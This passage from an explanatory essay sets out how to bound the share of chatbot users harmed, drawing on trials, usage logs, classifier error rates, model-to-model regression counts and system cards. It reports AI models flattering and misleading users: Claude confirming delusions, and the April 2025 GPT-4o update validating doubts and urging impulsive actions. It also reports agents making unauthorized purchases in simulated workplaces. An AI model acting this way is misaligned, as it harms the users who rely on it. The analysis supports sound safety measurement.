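By Tappin's standard, the medical trial has one of the better comparisons, because participants could use any source they normally would. The advice trial cannot show whether people would have been better off without a chatbot, because everyone talked to one. The deactivation trial comes closer, but people in the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus for staying off AI, compared with $5.71 in the one-day group. The money could have affected how they felt or how they spent their time.

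Tappin warns that the right comparison may also change as more people use AI. For example, a friend who would once have been free to talk may now be busy with a chatbot.

The choice of comparison also matters under the European Union's AI Act, which bans manipulative techniques that cause significant harm by leading people to "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken". According to Tappin, neither the Act nor its guidelines specify whether "otherwise" means without AI, with a different version of the AI, or with another source of information.

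### Which outcomes give useful limits

| Trial and outcome | Average result | Possible share harmed by the AI condition (computed here) |
|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues: naming a relevant condition | 33.5% with a model, 47% without | 13.5% to 47% |
| Bean and colleagues: choosing the right course of action | No significant difference, about 43% correct | 0% to 43% |
| Luettgau and colleagues: deterioration in depression or anxiety | 6% to 8% in every group | 0% to 8% |
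| Luettgau and colleagues: well-being score at follow-up | 0.02 lower with advice, not distinguishable from zero | About 0% to 100% |
| Zhao and colleagues: loneliness score | 0.099 standard deviations higher with AI | 4% to 100% |
| Guingrich and Graziano: loneliness score | No significant difference | Published results lack the groups' score distributions |
| Fang and colleagues: loneliness score | Slight fall over time in all groups | No group without a chatbot |

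Rare bad outcomes give the most useful upper limits on the share of users harmed. For a common yes/no outcome, a large enough difference in averages can prove that a substantial share were harmed, as it did for naming medical conditions, but the upper limit is usually high. Scores with small average differences do almost nothing to narrow the possible range.

A trial with scores is more informative if researchers count only losses above a certain size and use each person's score from before the trial. In the advice trial, well-being scores from any two surveys had a correlation of at least 0.89. At a correlation of 0.89, the standard deviation of later scores among people with the same starting score is √(1 − 0.89²) = 0.46 times that of the whole group. The table assumes that scores follow bell curves and that advice had no average effect at any starting score. The largest possible share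 of people who lose at least c standard deviations is then 2Φ(−c/2) without the starting scores and 2Φ(−c/0.91) with them.

| Loss that counts as harm | Largest possible share, from the groups' later scores alone | Largest possible share, using starting scores too |
|---|---|---|
| Any loss | 100% | 100% |
| At least 0.5 standard deviations | 80% | 58% |
| At least 1 standard deviation | 62% | 27% |
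| At least 2 standard deviations | 32% | 3% |

Knowing people's starting scores limits the possible share who lose a lot, but not the share who lose anything at all. It can also raise the lower end of the range. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower on well-being than those who had discussed hobbies. If one unit of the score is about one standard deviation, the smallest possible share harmed is 4% without the starting scores and 8% with them.

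Zhao and colleagues measured loneliness at the start of their trial and four more times during it, so they already have the data to calculate how many people could have become much lonelier because of AI use.

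## What harm counts from usage logs can show

Most trials of AI assistants involve a few hundred or a few thousand people, too few to study outcomes that affect fewer than one user in a thousand. Usage logs, the records developers keep of conversations with their systems, cover far more people. Developers search these logs with classifiers, programs that label conversations automatically, and publish the share of users or conversations that show signs of trouble. This share has no comparison group, so it does not show how often the same people would have been in trouble without the system.

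### What OpenAI and Anthropic counted

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for three kinds of trouble:

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

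Some users show more than one sign, so adding the rows would count them more than once. The 0.05% of messages also covers a broader category than the 0.15% of users, because it includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. If ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users, about 560,000 people a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million show signs of suicidal planning. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change significantly as its methods improve.

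In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", which could lead users to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. A conversation has severe potential for false beliefs if, for example, Claude confirms a delusion.

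| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions against the user's values | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

In *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026), a summary of the study for a general audience, Anthropic says that the research mainly measures potential "rather than confirmed harm".

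Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that this potential had become real, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had drafted. They found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of regretted or inauthentic actions in 0.018%. They think these figures are likely lower bounds, because many people who regret following advice never tell the chatbot. The rate of harm that Claude caused could still be below these figures, because someone who regretted sending Claude's draft might have written something just as regrettable alone.

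Anthropic later reported that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic, or too ready to agree with users, half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance. This is an improvement in the model's behaviour, but it does not show how many users were better off.

### What a rate among users implies

For a rare bad outcome, the share of users harmed lies between max(0, b1 − b0) and b1, where b0 is the users' rate of that outcome without the system and b1 is their rate with it. Usage logs can provide an estimate of b1 but not of b0, so with logs alone, the share harmed could be anywhere from zero to b1.

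Suppose OpenAI's 0.07% were an exact count of users with a psychosis or mania emergency. The table shows what 800 million weekly users would imply under different assumptions about b0:

| Assumed rate without ChatGPT, b0 | Possible share harmed | Possible number harmed in a week |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.06% to 0.07% | 480,000 to 560,000 |
| 0.05% | 0.02% to 0.07% | 160,000 to 560,000 |
| 0.07% or more | 0% to 0.07% | 0 to 560,000 |
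| Unknown | 0% to 0.07% | 0 to 560,000 |

The outcome has to be something that can also happen without the system, such as a psychotic episode. If analysts instead counted signs of an episode in ChatGPT conversations, b0 would be zero by definition, because there are no such conversations without ChatGPT, and ChatGPT would appear to have caused every case. Analysts should therefore treat the log as an imperfect measure of the person's condition.

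Emotional attachment to ChatGPT has a b0 of zero, since nobody becomes attached to a chatbot they never use. But the 0.15% of users who show this attachment are not necessarily all worse off. To find out whether it harms them, researchers would need to study another outcome, such as loneliness.

### The probability of causation

The probability of causation is the share of users with the bad outcome who would have avoided it without the system. Everyone harmed has the bad outcome, so dividing the share harmed by b1 gives:

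max(0, (b1 − b0)/b1) ≤ probability of causation ≤ min(1, (1 − b0)/b1)

*Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021) derives these bounds and shows that they are the tightest possible without further information or assumptions. The upper bound is below 1 only if b0 and b1 add up to more than 1, so it is always 1 for rare outcomes.

In the earlier example of psychiatric admissions, b0 is 0.2% and b1 is 0.3%, so the formula gives the same range as before, from one third to one.

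The lower end depends only on the risk ratio, b1 divided by b0. If the system more than doubles the risk, the probability of causation is above 50%, which civil courts often treat as enough to establish responsibility. In an example from *Bounding the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* (2014), 30 people die in a group exposed to a drug and 12 in an equally large unexposed group. The risk ratio is 2.5, so the drug caused at least 60% of the deaths in the exposed group.

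A risk ratio below 2 leaves open whether the probability that the system caused a given harm exceeds 50%. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) therefore warns against concluding from such a ratio that the system probably wasn't to blame. The ratio in the admissions example is 1.5, so the probability there could be above or below 50%.

Covariates can help, and *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) shows how to calculate sharp bounds and confidence intervals that use them. Suppose a tenth of users have a history of mental illness:

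| Users | Admitted without the chatbot | Admitted with it | Minimum probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a history of mental illness (10%) | 1.1% | 2.55% | 57% |
| Without such a history (90%) | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0% |
| All, ignoring history | 0.2% | 0.3% | 33% |
| All, using history | 0.2% | 0.3% | 48% |

The overall minimum rises from 33% to 48% because the fall in admissions among other users no longer offsets the rise among those with a history of mental illness. An admitted user with such a history can now show that the chatbot probably caused the admission.

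### Excess cases and caused cases

In the admissions example, the excess of 1,000 admissions per million users is the number the chatbot caused minus the number it prevented, so the chatbot may have caused more than 1,000 per million.

Tian and Pearl show in *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) that the excess cases among users divided by all cases among users equals the probability of causation if the system prevents no cases and the comparison between users and non-users is fair. If the comparison is fair but the system might prevent some cases, the fraction is only a minimum for that probability. For example, OpenAI trains ChatGPT to direct people with suicidal thoughts to crisis helplines, so it could avert some crises while causing others.

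The excess can also miss harm from bad outcomes happening sooner. Suppose the same 2% of people would have a psychiatric admission at some point in their lives with or without a chatbot, but the chatbot brings each first admission forward by five years. The lifetime excess is zero, and nobody counts as harmed if the outcome is whether a person is ever admitted.

### Conversations, users and weeks

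Converting a rate per conversation into a rate per user requires knowing how the bad conversations are distributed across users. Suppose 1,000 people each have ten conversations in a week, and ten of the 10,000 conversations (0.1%) show severe signs. If each of the ten came from a different person, 1% of users are affected, but if all ten came from the same person, only 0.1% are.

Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for false beliefs. The number of people could be much smaller. In their later study of personal guidance, Anthropic's researchers filtered a million conversations for unique users, which left about 639,000. Filtering stops heavy users from counting more than once, but a user whose sampled conversation looks harmless may have had a harmful one on another day.

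The share of users affected over a year also can't be calculated from a weekly rate alone. If the same 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, the annual rate would also be 0.07%. If different users showed them each week, it would be 52 times as high, or 3.6%, assuming the same people use ChatGPT all year. The upper limit on the share harmed over a year could therefore be anywhere in that range.

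### Classifier errors

When a sign is rare, even an accurate classifier may produce more false alarms than correct detections. Suppose 700 in a million users have a psychosis or mania emergency, and a classifier detects 90% of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 630 users correctly and about 1,000 wrongly.

- It correctly flags 630 users (90% of 700).
- It wrongly flags 999 users (0.1% of 999,300).
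- The developer reports a rate of 0.16%, more than twice the true rate, and only 39% of the flagged users have an emergency.

OpenAI acknowledges this problem and says it has to accept some false alarms in order to detect enough of the real cases. It does not give the false-alarm rate, and a reported rate of 0.07% is compatible with very different true rates:

| Unaffected users wrongly flagged | Real cases detected | True rate if the reported rate is 0.07% |
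|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0.14% |
| 0% | 100% | 0.07% |
| 0.05% | 80% | 0.025% |
| 0.07% | Any share | 0% |

A reported rate is an upper limit on the share of users harmed only if the classifier's false alarms equal or outnumber the real cases it misses.

Sharma and colleagues used one model to discard conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as coding help, and a stronger model to rate the remaining 110,000. They compared the stronger model's ratings with a person's ratings of 50 conversations. The ratings were identical 74% of the time and within one level of each other 96% of the time.

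That check is too small to show how many of the severe cases are real. The severe rate for false beliefs corresponds to about 1,140 conversations. If the stronger model had wrongly rated 1% of the 110,000 conversations as severe, that would produce about 1,100 severe ratings, and 50 conversations are too few to rule out a 1% error rate. Mistaking moderate cases for severe ones also matters, because moderate cases are about five times as common. If the model rated one in ten moderate cases as severe, these would make up about half of the severe total.

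There are also errors in the other direction. In a separate test, the first model discarded about 12% of the conversations that the stronger model rated as having moderate or severe potential. Sharma and colleagues say their results are not high-precision estimates.

### Who turns to chatbots

An analyst might try to estimate b0 from people who do not use the system. But people in distress may be more likely to seek out a chatbot. Here is an invented example in which the chatbot affects nobody:

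| | Users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Already in distress | 50% | 25% |
| Admission rate among people in distress | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Admission rate among everyone else | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Overall admission rate | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The overall rates are the same as in the earlier example, so applying the formula would suggest that the chatbot caused at least a third of its users' admissions, when in fact it caused none. The formula requires the admission rate that users would have had without the chatbot, which here is 0.3%. *Individual Causation with Biased Data* (2023) notes that the rate among unexposed people can be used for this if exposure is unrelated to how people would fare without it.

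The bias can also hide harm. If users of an assistant tend to be healthier than non-users to begin with, their rate of bad outcomes may look normal even though the assistant has raised it.

Hospital records can confirm that people were ill, but they don't show whether the illness or the chatbot use came first. *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study at a large medical center, where 61% of "AI psychosis" cases involved patients in their first episode of psychosis. Such patients may be especially vulnerable to chatbots that validate distorted beliefs, but they may also have turned to a chatbot as they became ill, to discuss beliefs they had already begun to form. Judging whether 61% is unusual would also require knowing what share of the center's other psychosis patients were in their first episode.

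Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) studied about 2,000 Claude users and found that their wellbeing tended to be more closely linked to how they approached AI than to how much they used Claude. This link could arise because some ways of using AI are better for people, or because people who are doing well use it differently.

### Harm that leaves no trace

Usage logs cannot show what happens after a user leaves the chat. Someone who follows bad advice and loses a job may never mention it to the chatbot, and someone who goes into hospital may just stop appearing among the weekly users.

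Users may also not realize anything is wrong. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. Users who had adopted false beliefs and appeared to act on them also rated their conversations favourably. Low ratings are therefore a poor way to find this kind of harm.

Other harm comes from what AI use displaces. In the deactivation trial by Zhao and colleagues, 84.4% of participants said they used AI most often for productivity, yet giving it up made people less lonely on average. Someone who asks a chatbot instead of a colleague for help with a spreadsheet may lose some human contact, but a classifier would not flag the conversation. The 0.07% limit on harm through psychosis or mania does not cover this kind of harm.

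### Adding a comparison group

A staggered rollout can provide the missing comparison. Suppose a developer gives a random half of its chatbot's 20 million users a feature that remembers past conversations, a month before the rest get it. During that month, 0.07% of users with the feature have a psychosis or mania emergency, compared with 0.06% of the others. The share harmed by the feature is then between 0.01% and 0.07%, and the feature caused at least 14% of the emergencies among users who had it.

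With 10 million people in each group, the margin of error for the difference in emergency rates is about 0.002 percentage points. In a trial with 1,000 people in each group, the expected number of emergencies would be less than one per group. Randomizing access within a large user base therefore lets researchers study harms too rare for an ordinary trial.

Comparing users with and without the memory feature also makes classifier errors less damaging. If the classifier is equally accurate in both groups, its false alarms largely cancel out when the developer subtracts one rate from the other. Missed cases make the difference smaller, so it is still a minimum for the share harmed, apart from sampling error. But if people confide more in a chatbot that remembers them, the classifier will detect more emergencies in that group even if the feature harms nobody. The developer could check for this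 by surveying both groups or, with their consent, using medical records.

Comparing chatbot users with people who have no chatbot requires measuring outcomes outside the log, because people without one have no conversations to classify. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) combined usage analysis with the randomized trial by Fang and colleagues, but everyone in that trial used ChatGPT. Similarly, the memory rollout would compare the new feature only with the old chatbot, and only for harm that appears within a month.

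Comparing rates of harm before and after a release is much less reliable than comparing randomly assigned groups of users. In conversations that users had rated, Sharma and colleagues found that moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025, roughly when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to the new models, because the people giving feedback may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. If Anthropic had given the models to a random half of users first, these changes would have affected both halves alike.

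Researchers outside the companies cannot run such a rollout. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that data on real-world AI use is concentrated in a few laboratories. In a pilot that year, three outside groups designed their own studies of Claude usage, and Anthropic collected the data and gave it to them in aggregate form. Estimating b0 would also require data on comparable people without Claude.

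## Comparing two models on the same prompts

In many alignment evaluations, developers run an old and a new model on the same prompts. They see both results for every prompt, so they can count the prompts on which the new model does worse. Developers can't get this count from usage logs, which have no comparison group, or from a trial, which shows each person under only one condition.

Suppose two models each give an acceptable answer to 80% of 1,000 prompts. The averages alone would allow anywhere from 0 to 20% of prompts to have got worse. Matching the results prompt by prompt gives the actual figure:

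| | Old model acceptable | Old model unacceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model acceptable | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| New model unacceptable | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The new model does worse on 6% of prompts and better on another 6%. In a trial with people, researchers know only the totals in this table.

### Regressions after model updates

A regression, or negative flip, is a prompt that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted regressions after updates to several open-weight models. The table covers three of these updates, tested on 3,000 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Its ranges are calculated from the average scores.

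| Update | Change in accuracy | Share made worse, from averages alone | Share made worse, counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | +2.1 points | 0% to 41.5% | 12.2% |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | −0.6 points | 0.6% to 31.7% | 9.2% |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | +14.2 points | 0% to 29.3% | 7.2% |

Sheng and Lu report regressions as a share of the questions the old model got right, which gives higher figures of 25% to 29%. These figures can't be compared directly with those from studies that use a different denominator.

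Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, studied models that grade how well a passage answers a search query. They kept the instructions fixed, changed only the model, and counted a grade as correct if it matched a human's. Moving from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash produced regressions in 2.3% of cases, while moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini produced them in 28%.

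Yu and colleagues describe the 28% as a share of the grades that GPT-4o Mini got right, but their accuracy figures show it must be a share of all grades. Accuracy fell by about 21 percentage points, from roughly 58% to 37%, so at least 21% of all grades must have gone from right to wrong. Losing 28% of the correct grades would lower accuracy by only 16 points.

The regression rate also depends on the instructions. When the models instead had to check each passage against a list of questions, the move to GPT-5 Mini produced regressions in only 11.5% of cases. A developer who measures the rate with one set of instructions can't assume it will hold for customers who use others.

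Sheng and Lu also tried to predict regressions, so that a developer could send risky prompts back to the old model. In three tests, they rerouted the riskiest 10% of prompts. The better of two warning signs identified 29% to 40% of regressions, but rerouting also lost some of the new model's improvements. Accuracy clearly rose in only one test.

### When the same model gives different answers

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same model may answer a prompt well once and badly the next time. Suppose the old and new models each have an independent 80% chance of success on every prompt. In a single run of each model, 16% of prompts (0.8 × 0.2) will appear to get worse and another 16% to improve, even though no prompt's chance of success has changed.

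Evaluators can reduce this randomness by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model always choose the word it rates most probable. Some variation remains because computers round numbers differently depending on the hardware and how they group requests. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) reports two runs of Llama 3.1 8B at temperature zero on about 25,000 benchmark questions. Accuracy differed by only 0.02 percentage points between the runs, but 1.3% of answers changed from right to wrong or wrong to right.

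They also tested compressed versions of the model, which are cheaper to run. The shares below are calculated from their published accuracy differences and flip rates.

| Change to the model | Questions made worse | Questions improved |
|---|---|---|
| None (second run) | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Different hardware | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| 8-bit compression of the model | 4.3% | 4.4% |
| 8-bit compression of stored intermediate results | 4.9% | 4.1% |
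| 4-bit compression of the model's weights | 7.2% | 5.5% |

Kübler and colleagues recommend a version of McNemar's test, which dates from 1947. It uses only the questions on which the two models' results differ. If the models are equally accurate, each difference is as likely to be a loss as a gain. If losses outnumber gains by a margin that would rarely occur by chance, that is evidence that the new model is less accurate. The test flagged the last two rows of the table but not the 8-bit compressed model, where losses and gains were almost equal.

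The test therefore detects a worse average, and a model can pass it while doing worse on many questions. Kübler and colleagues see no accuracy concern with the 8-bit model. But it did worse on 4.3% of questions, compared with 0.6% when the original model was rerun, and someone who cares about the share of questions made worse would still want to know why. Compression may have damaged the model's ability to answer those questions, or it may have changed which answer the model chose when two were almost equally probable. One run of each model is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

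### Repeated runs

Evaluators can estimate a prompt's chance of success with each model by running it many times on both. They can then count the prompt as worse only if that chance has fallen. This is similar to one remedy for the Russian roulette paradox, which defines harm as a fall in a person's own chances. In the example where every prompt has an 80% chance of success with both models, the share made worse is then zero.

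*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates prediction noise, the variation between a model's answers to the same question, from data noise, the variation due to which questions are in a benchmark. Averaging repeated runs reduces only prediction noise, but that is typically the larger of the two when evaluators compare models question by question. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models' scores must usually differ by about 11 percentage points to be statistically distinguishable if evaluators ignore that both models answered the same problems. Comparing the models problem by problem reduces this to 8 points, and averaging repeated runs as well reduces it to between 2 and 4.

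Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked older and newer versions of Llama and Qwen 2,000 questions, ten times each. He borrowed a method from clinical psychology that counts a change as reliable if it is large compared with the measurement error. For the Llama update, he compared the results with single runs at temperature zero:

- Of 329 questions where the single answer changed between right and wrong, 83 showed no reliable change over ten runs.
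- Of 425 questions with a reliable change over ten runs, 179 showed no change in the single answer.

Single runs can therefore both overstate and miss changes. But Cacioli's threshold is too low for questions of medium difficulty. He used the same measurement error for all questions, so a shift of two correct answers in ten was enough to count as reliable. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, two sets of ten runs will differ by at least two correct answers about half the time.

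Many of the changes he found were far too large to be noise. By his measure, the Qwen update reliably changed accuracy on 560 questions, and on half of those the share of correct answers changed by at least 90 percentage points.

Evaluators can guard against false alarms by rerunning the flagged prompts with both models and checking whether the gap persists, as in a repeated crossover trial.

Even unlimited runs can't determine how often the new model would fail when the old one would have succeeded. If each model has an 80% chance of success on a prompt, this could again happen on anywhere from 0 to 20% of occasions, because the user gets only one answer each time.

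### Shared random draws

Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, propose giving both models the same random draws. A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token. The software then draws a random number for each token and picks the one with the highest total of:

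log(probability of the token) + random number

In coupled generation, both models use the same random numbers to pick each token, which in practice means running them with the same random seed. Two identical models will then give identical answers, and similar models will often agree. The random numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, so each model still picks each token with the probability it assigns to that token.

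Coupling leaves each model's success rate unchanged and affects only how the two models' answers are paired. The table shows this for a prompt with one right and one wrong answer. The last row is an artificial case in which draws that favour the right answer for one model favour the wrong answer for the other.

| Random draws | Worse, if both models have an 80% chance | Worse, if the chance falls from 80% to 70% | Better, if the chance falls from 80% to 70% |
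|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Independent | 16% | 24% | 14% |
| Opposed | 20% | 30% | 20% |

The update has the same average effect in every row, but the share made worse ranges from the lowest possible value to the highest.

#### Fewer samples and different rankings

Sharing draws makes average scores easier to compare, because neither model can get luckier draws than the other. Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared two small Llama models on computer science questions and found that sharing draws let them estimate the difference in scores equally well with 40% fewer samples. The reduction was as high as 75% for very similar models, such as a model and its compressed version, and almost zero for very different ones.

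Coupling can change how models rank. Models are often ranked by win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's. Corvelo Benz and colleagues had GPT-4o judge answers from six models to 500 questions. Llama 3.1 8B and a compressed version of it tied for first place when the draws were independent, but the original ranked first alone when the draws were shared.

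They also give an invented example of three models and two prompts, where the chances of a good answer are:

| Model | First prompt | Second prompt | Average success | Win rate, independent draws | Win rate, shared draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 100% | 70% | 15.5% | 5.3% |
| B | 48% | 90% | 69% | 15.7% | 2.3% |
| C | 50% | 89% | 69.5% | 16.2% | 3.0% |

Model A has the best average, but with independent draws it has the lowest win rate. With shared draws, the ranking by win rate matches the ranking by average. The win rates are low because most comparisons are ties, in which both answers are good or both are bad.

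#### An assumption about what would have happened

When two models share random draws, the answer the other model would have given on the same occasion depends on how the software turns random numbers into tokens. Corvelo Benz and colleagues focus on methods that satisfy counterfactual stability. With two possible answers, this means that the model with the better chance of the right answer never gets it wrong when the other model gets it right with the same draws. This is the monotonicity assumption applied to each prompt.

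Other methods pair the models' answers differently but produce the same success rates, so no record of the answers could show which pairing is correct. Corvelo Benz and colleagues accept that counterfactual stability may not always be appropriate and needs justification for each application. A developer can use shared draws to save computing time without assuming anything about counterfactuals. But someone who reports the resulting share of worse answers as a fact about users assumes that the same draw would have applied to a user with either model.

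### Win rates between different people

Medical researchers also use win rates, but they compare different people. They pair patients who received a treatment with patients who did not, and count how often the treated patient did better. The resulting win rate can differ widely from the share of patients who benefit.

Suppose a trial measures users' well-being as 0, 1 or 2, and the population consists of three equal groups:

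| | First group | Second group | Third group | Helped | Harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | 0 → 1 | 1 → 2 | 2 → 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Population 2 | 0 → 2 | 1 → 0 | 2 → 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

In both populations, a third of users have each score without the system and a third have each score with it, so the trial results and the win rate are identical. If we compare a random user who has the system with a random user who doesn't, the first does better a third of the time, worse a third of the time and the same otherwise. Equal wins and losses are therefore consistent with both a system that helps most people and one that harms most people.

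The win rate can even favour a system that harms the majority. Suppose it lowers the scores of 60% of users from 3 to 2 and raises those of the other 40% from 1 to 4. A random user with the system beats a random user without it 64% of the time:

- 40% of users with the system score 4, which beats everyone without it.
- The other 60% score 2, which beats the 40% of users without it who score 1. This adds 24% (0.6 × 0.4).

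Even and Josse (2025), in *Rethinking the Win Ratio*, call this reversal Hand's paradox, after a 1992 paper by the statistician David Hand. *Generalized Odds for Ordinal Outcomes* (2026) constructs a similar case: comparing groups gives odds of 1.86 in favour of a treatment, but a given patient has only a 31% chance of doing better with it.

The mistake appears in published work. In 2016 Eugene Demidenko recommended the "D-value", the probability that a randomly chosen person given a new treatment has a higher outcome than a randomly chosen person given the old one. *On Causal Inferences for Personalized Medicine* (Greenland, Fay et al., 2020) traces his erroneous causal claims about this measure to hidden assumptions. The D-value compares two different people, while the probability that a patient benefits depends on comparing the same person's outcomes under the two treatments.

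Even and Josse suggest comparing people who have the same covariates. If a covariate separated the 60% from the 40% in the example above, every comparison within the larger group would be a loss and every comparison within the smaller group would be a win, so the share of wins would correctly equal the 40% who benefit. But in general, the share of wins equals the share who benefit only if the two potential outcomes are independent among people with the same covariates. Even and Josse consider that unlikely, and offer their measure as a closer approximation than the usual win rate.

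#### Two answers side by side

Evaluators often show one user two chatbots' answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. This avoids Hand's paradox, because the same person judges both answers. If 40% of users prefer the old model's answer, evaluators have counted that preference directly, although some users might have chosen differently under another random draw.

But a user's preference between two answers doesn't measure how each would affect them. Suppose a user asks whether to confront a friend, and prefers the answer that agrees the friend is at fault. To learn which answer was better for the user, we would need to know how the friendship would have fared after each, but the user can act on only one. Users may also prefer answers that harm them, as the favourable ratings in the study by Sharma and colleagues suggest.

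### From prompts to users

Counting regressions does not give the share of users harmed, even if the prompts come from real users and the grading is perfect, because the regressions could fall on a few users or be spread across many. If the new model gives better answers on as many prompts as it gives worse ones, each user could get an equal number of both, and it would be unclear whether anyone is worse off.

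The effect of a worse answer also depends on what the user does with it. One programmer notices that the code doesn't run and asks again, while another misses an error and releases it in a product. In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, models working alone did far better than the people using them, so an update could improve a model's own answers without helping its users.

Longer conversations are harder to compare because a user's second message depends on the model's first reply. If a developer replays an old conversation with a new model, the user's later messages respond to things the new model never wrote. The developer can compare both models' first replies to the same prompt, but has no record of how the user would have responded to the new model's reply.

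## What a deployment evaluation should report

Developers usually publish a system card with each major model, describing the tests they ran and the results. Many of these tests concern conversations with users, including users in distress. But the cards of autumn 2026 mostly compare a new model's replies with an older model's, and this comparison does not give a range for the share of users harmed.

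### System cards in autumn 2026

The main measure for sensitive conversations in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is the safe completion rate, the share of test conversations in which the model's reply and actions stay within OpenAI's safety policies. OpenAI built the tests around cases in which its existing models did not respond ideally, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. For mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, a simulated user holds a long and difficult conversation with the model, and OpenAI reports the share of the model's messages that comply with its policies. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all three topics.

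The card reports separate results for users under 18, and Astra improved in all six categories tested. These results measure how well the model follows OpenAI's rules for teenagers, so they are not average effects on a subgroup.

One of OpenAI's comparisons is enough to calculate a range for the share of tasks on which one model did worse than another, but not for the share of users harmed. In simulated workplaces, with the instructions users get by default, GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorized purchase, in 8.0% of tasks, and Astra did so in 3.0%. If both models attempted the same tasks, then in between 0 and 3.0% of them Astra caused an unintended outcome and GPT-5.6 Sol did not. OpenAI could calculate the exact share by comparing the two models' results on each task.

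Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 also compares the new models with earlier ones. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 in longer conversations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model's safety results as broadly comparable to those of Claude Opus 5, but Opus 5.5 did better in long conversations about biological weapons and worse in those about surveillance and influence operations.

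Anthropic called one of its Mythos 5.1 results inconclusive, partly because the test, which involved a covert influence campaign, used simulated targets instead of people. The same caution applies to simulated users in distress. Transluce, an independent evaluator, ran more than 50,000 simulated conversations between users in crisis and 77 model variants, and found that newer models respond much better to obvious crises. This is good evidence about how the models reply, but it can't show whether users are better or worse off afterward, because the users were simulated.

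Google's documents are similar in form. The older *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* gives results from automated content-safety tests as percentage changes from another model. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the risks of weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

A percentage change is hard to use without the underlying rates. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), an update cut undesired replies in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. A cut of 70% could take the rate from 10% to 3%, or from 1% to 0.3%. At most 3% of conversations could have gotten worse in the first case, and at most 0.3% in the second.

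### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of a release that went wrong after its tests had gone well. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. The company reported that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

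The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was an additional training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. OpenAI also ran A/B tests with a small number of users. Ratings, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use suggested that people liked the new version. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's launch process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

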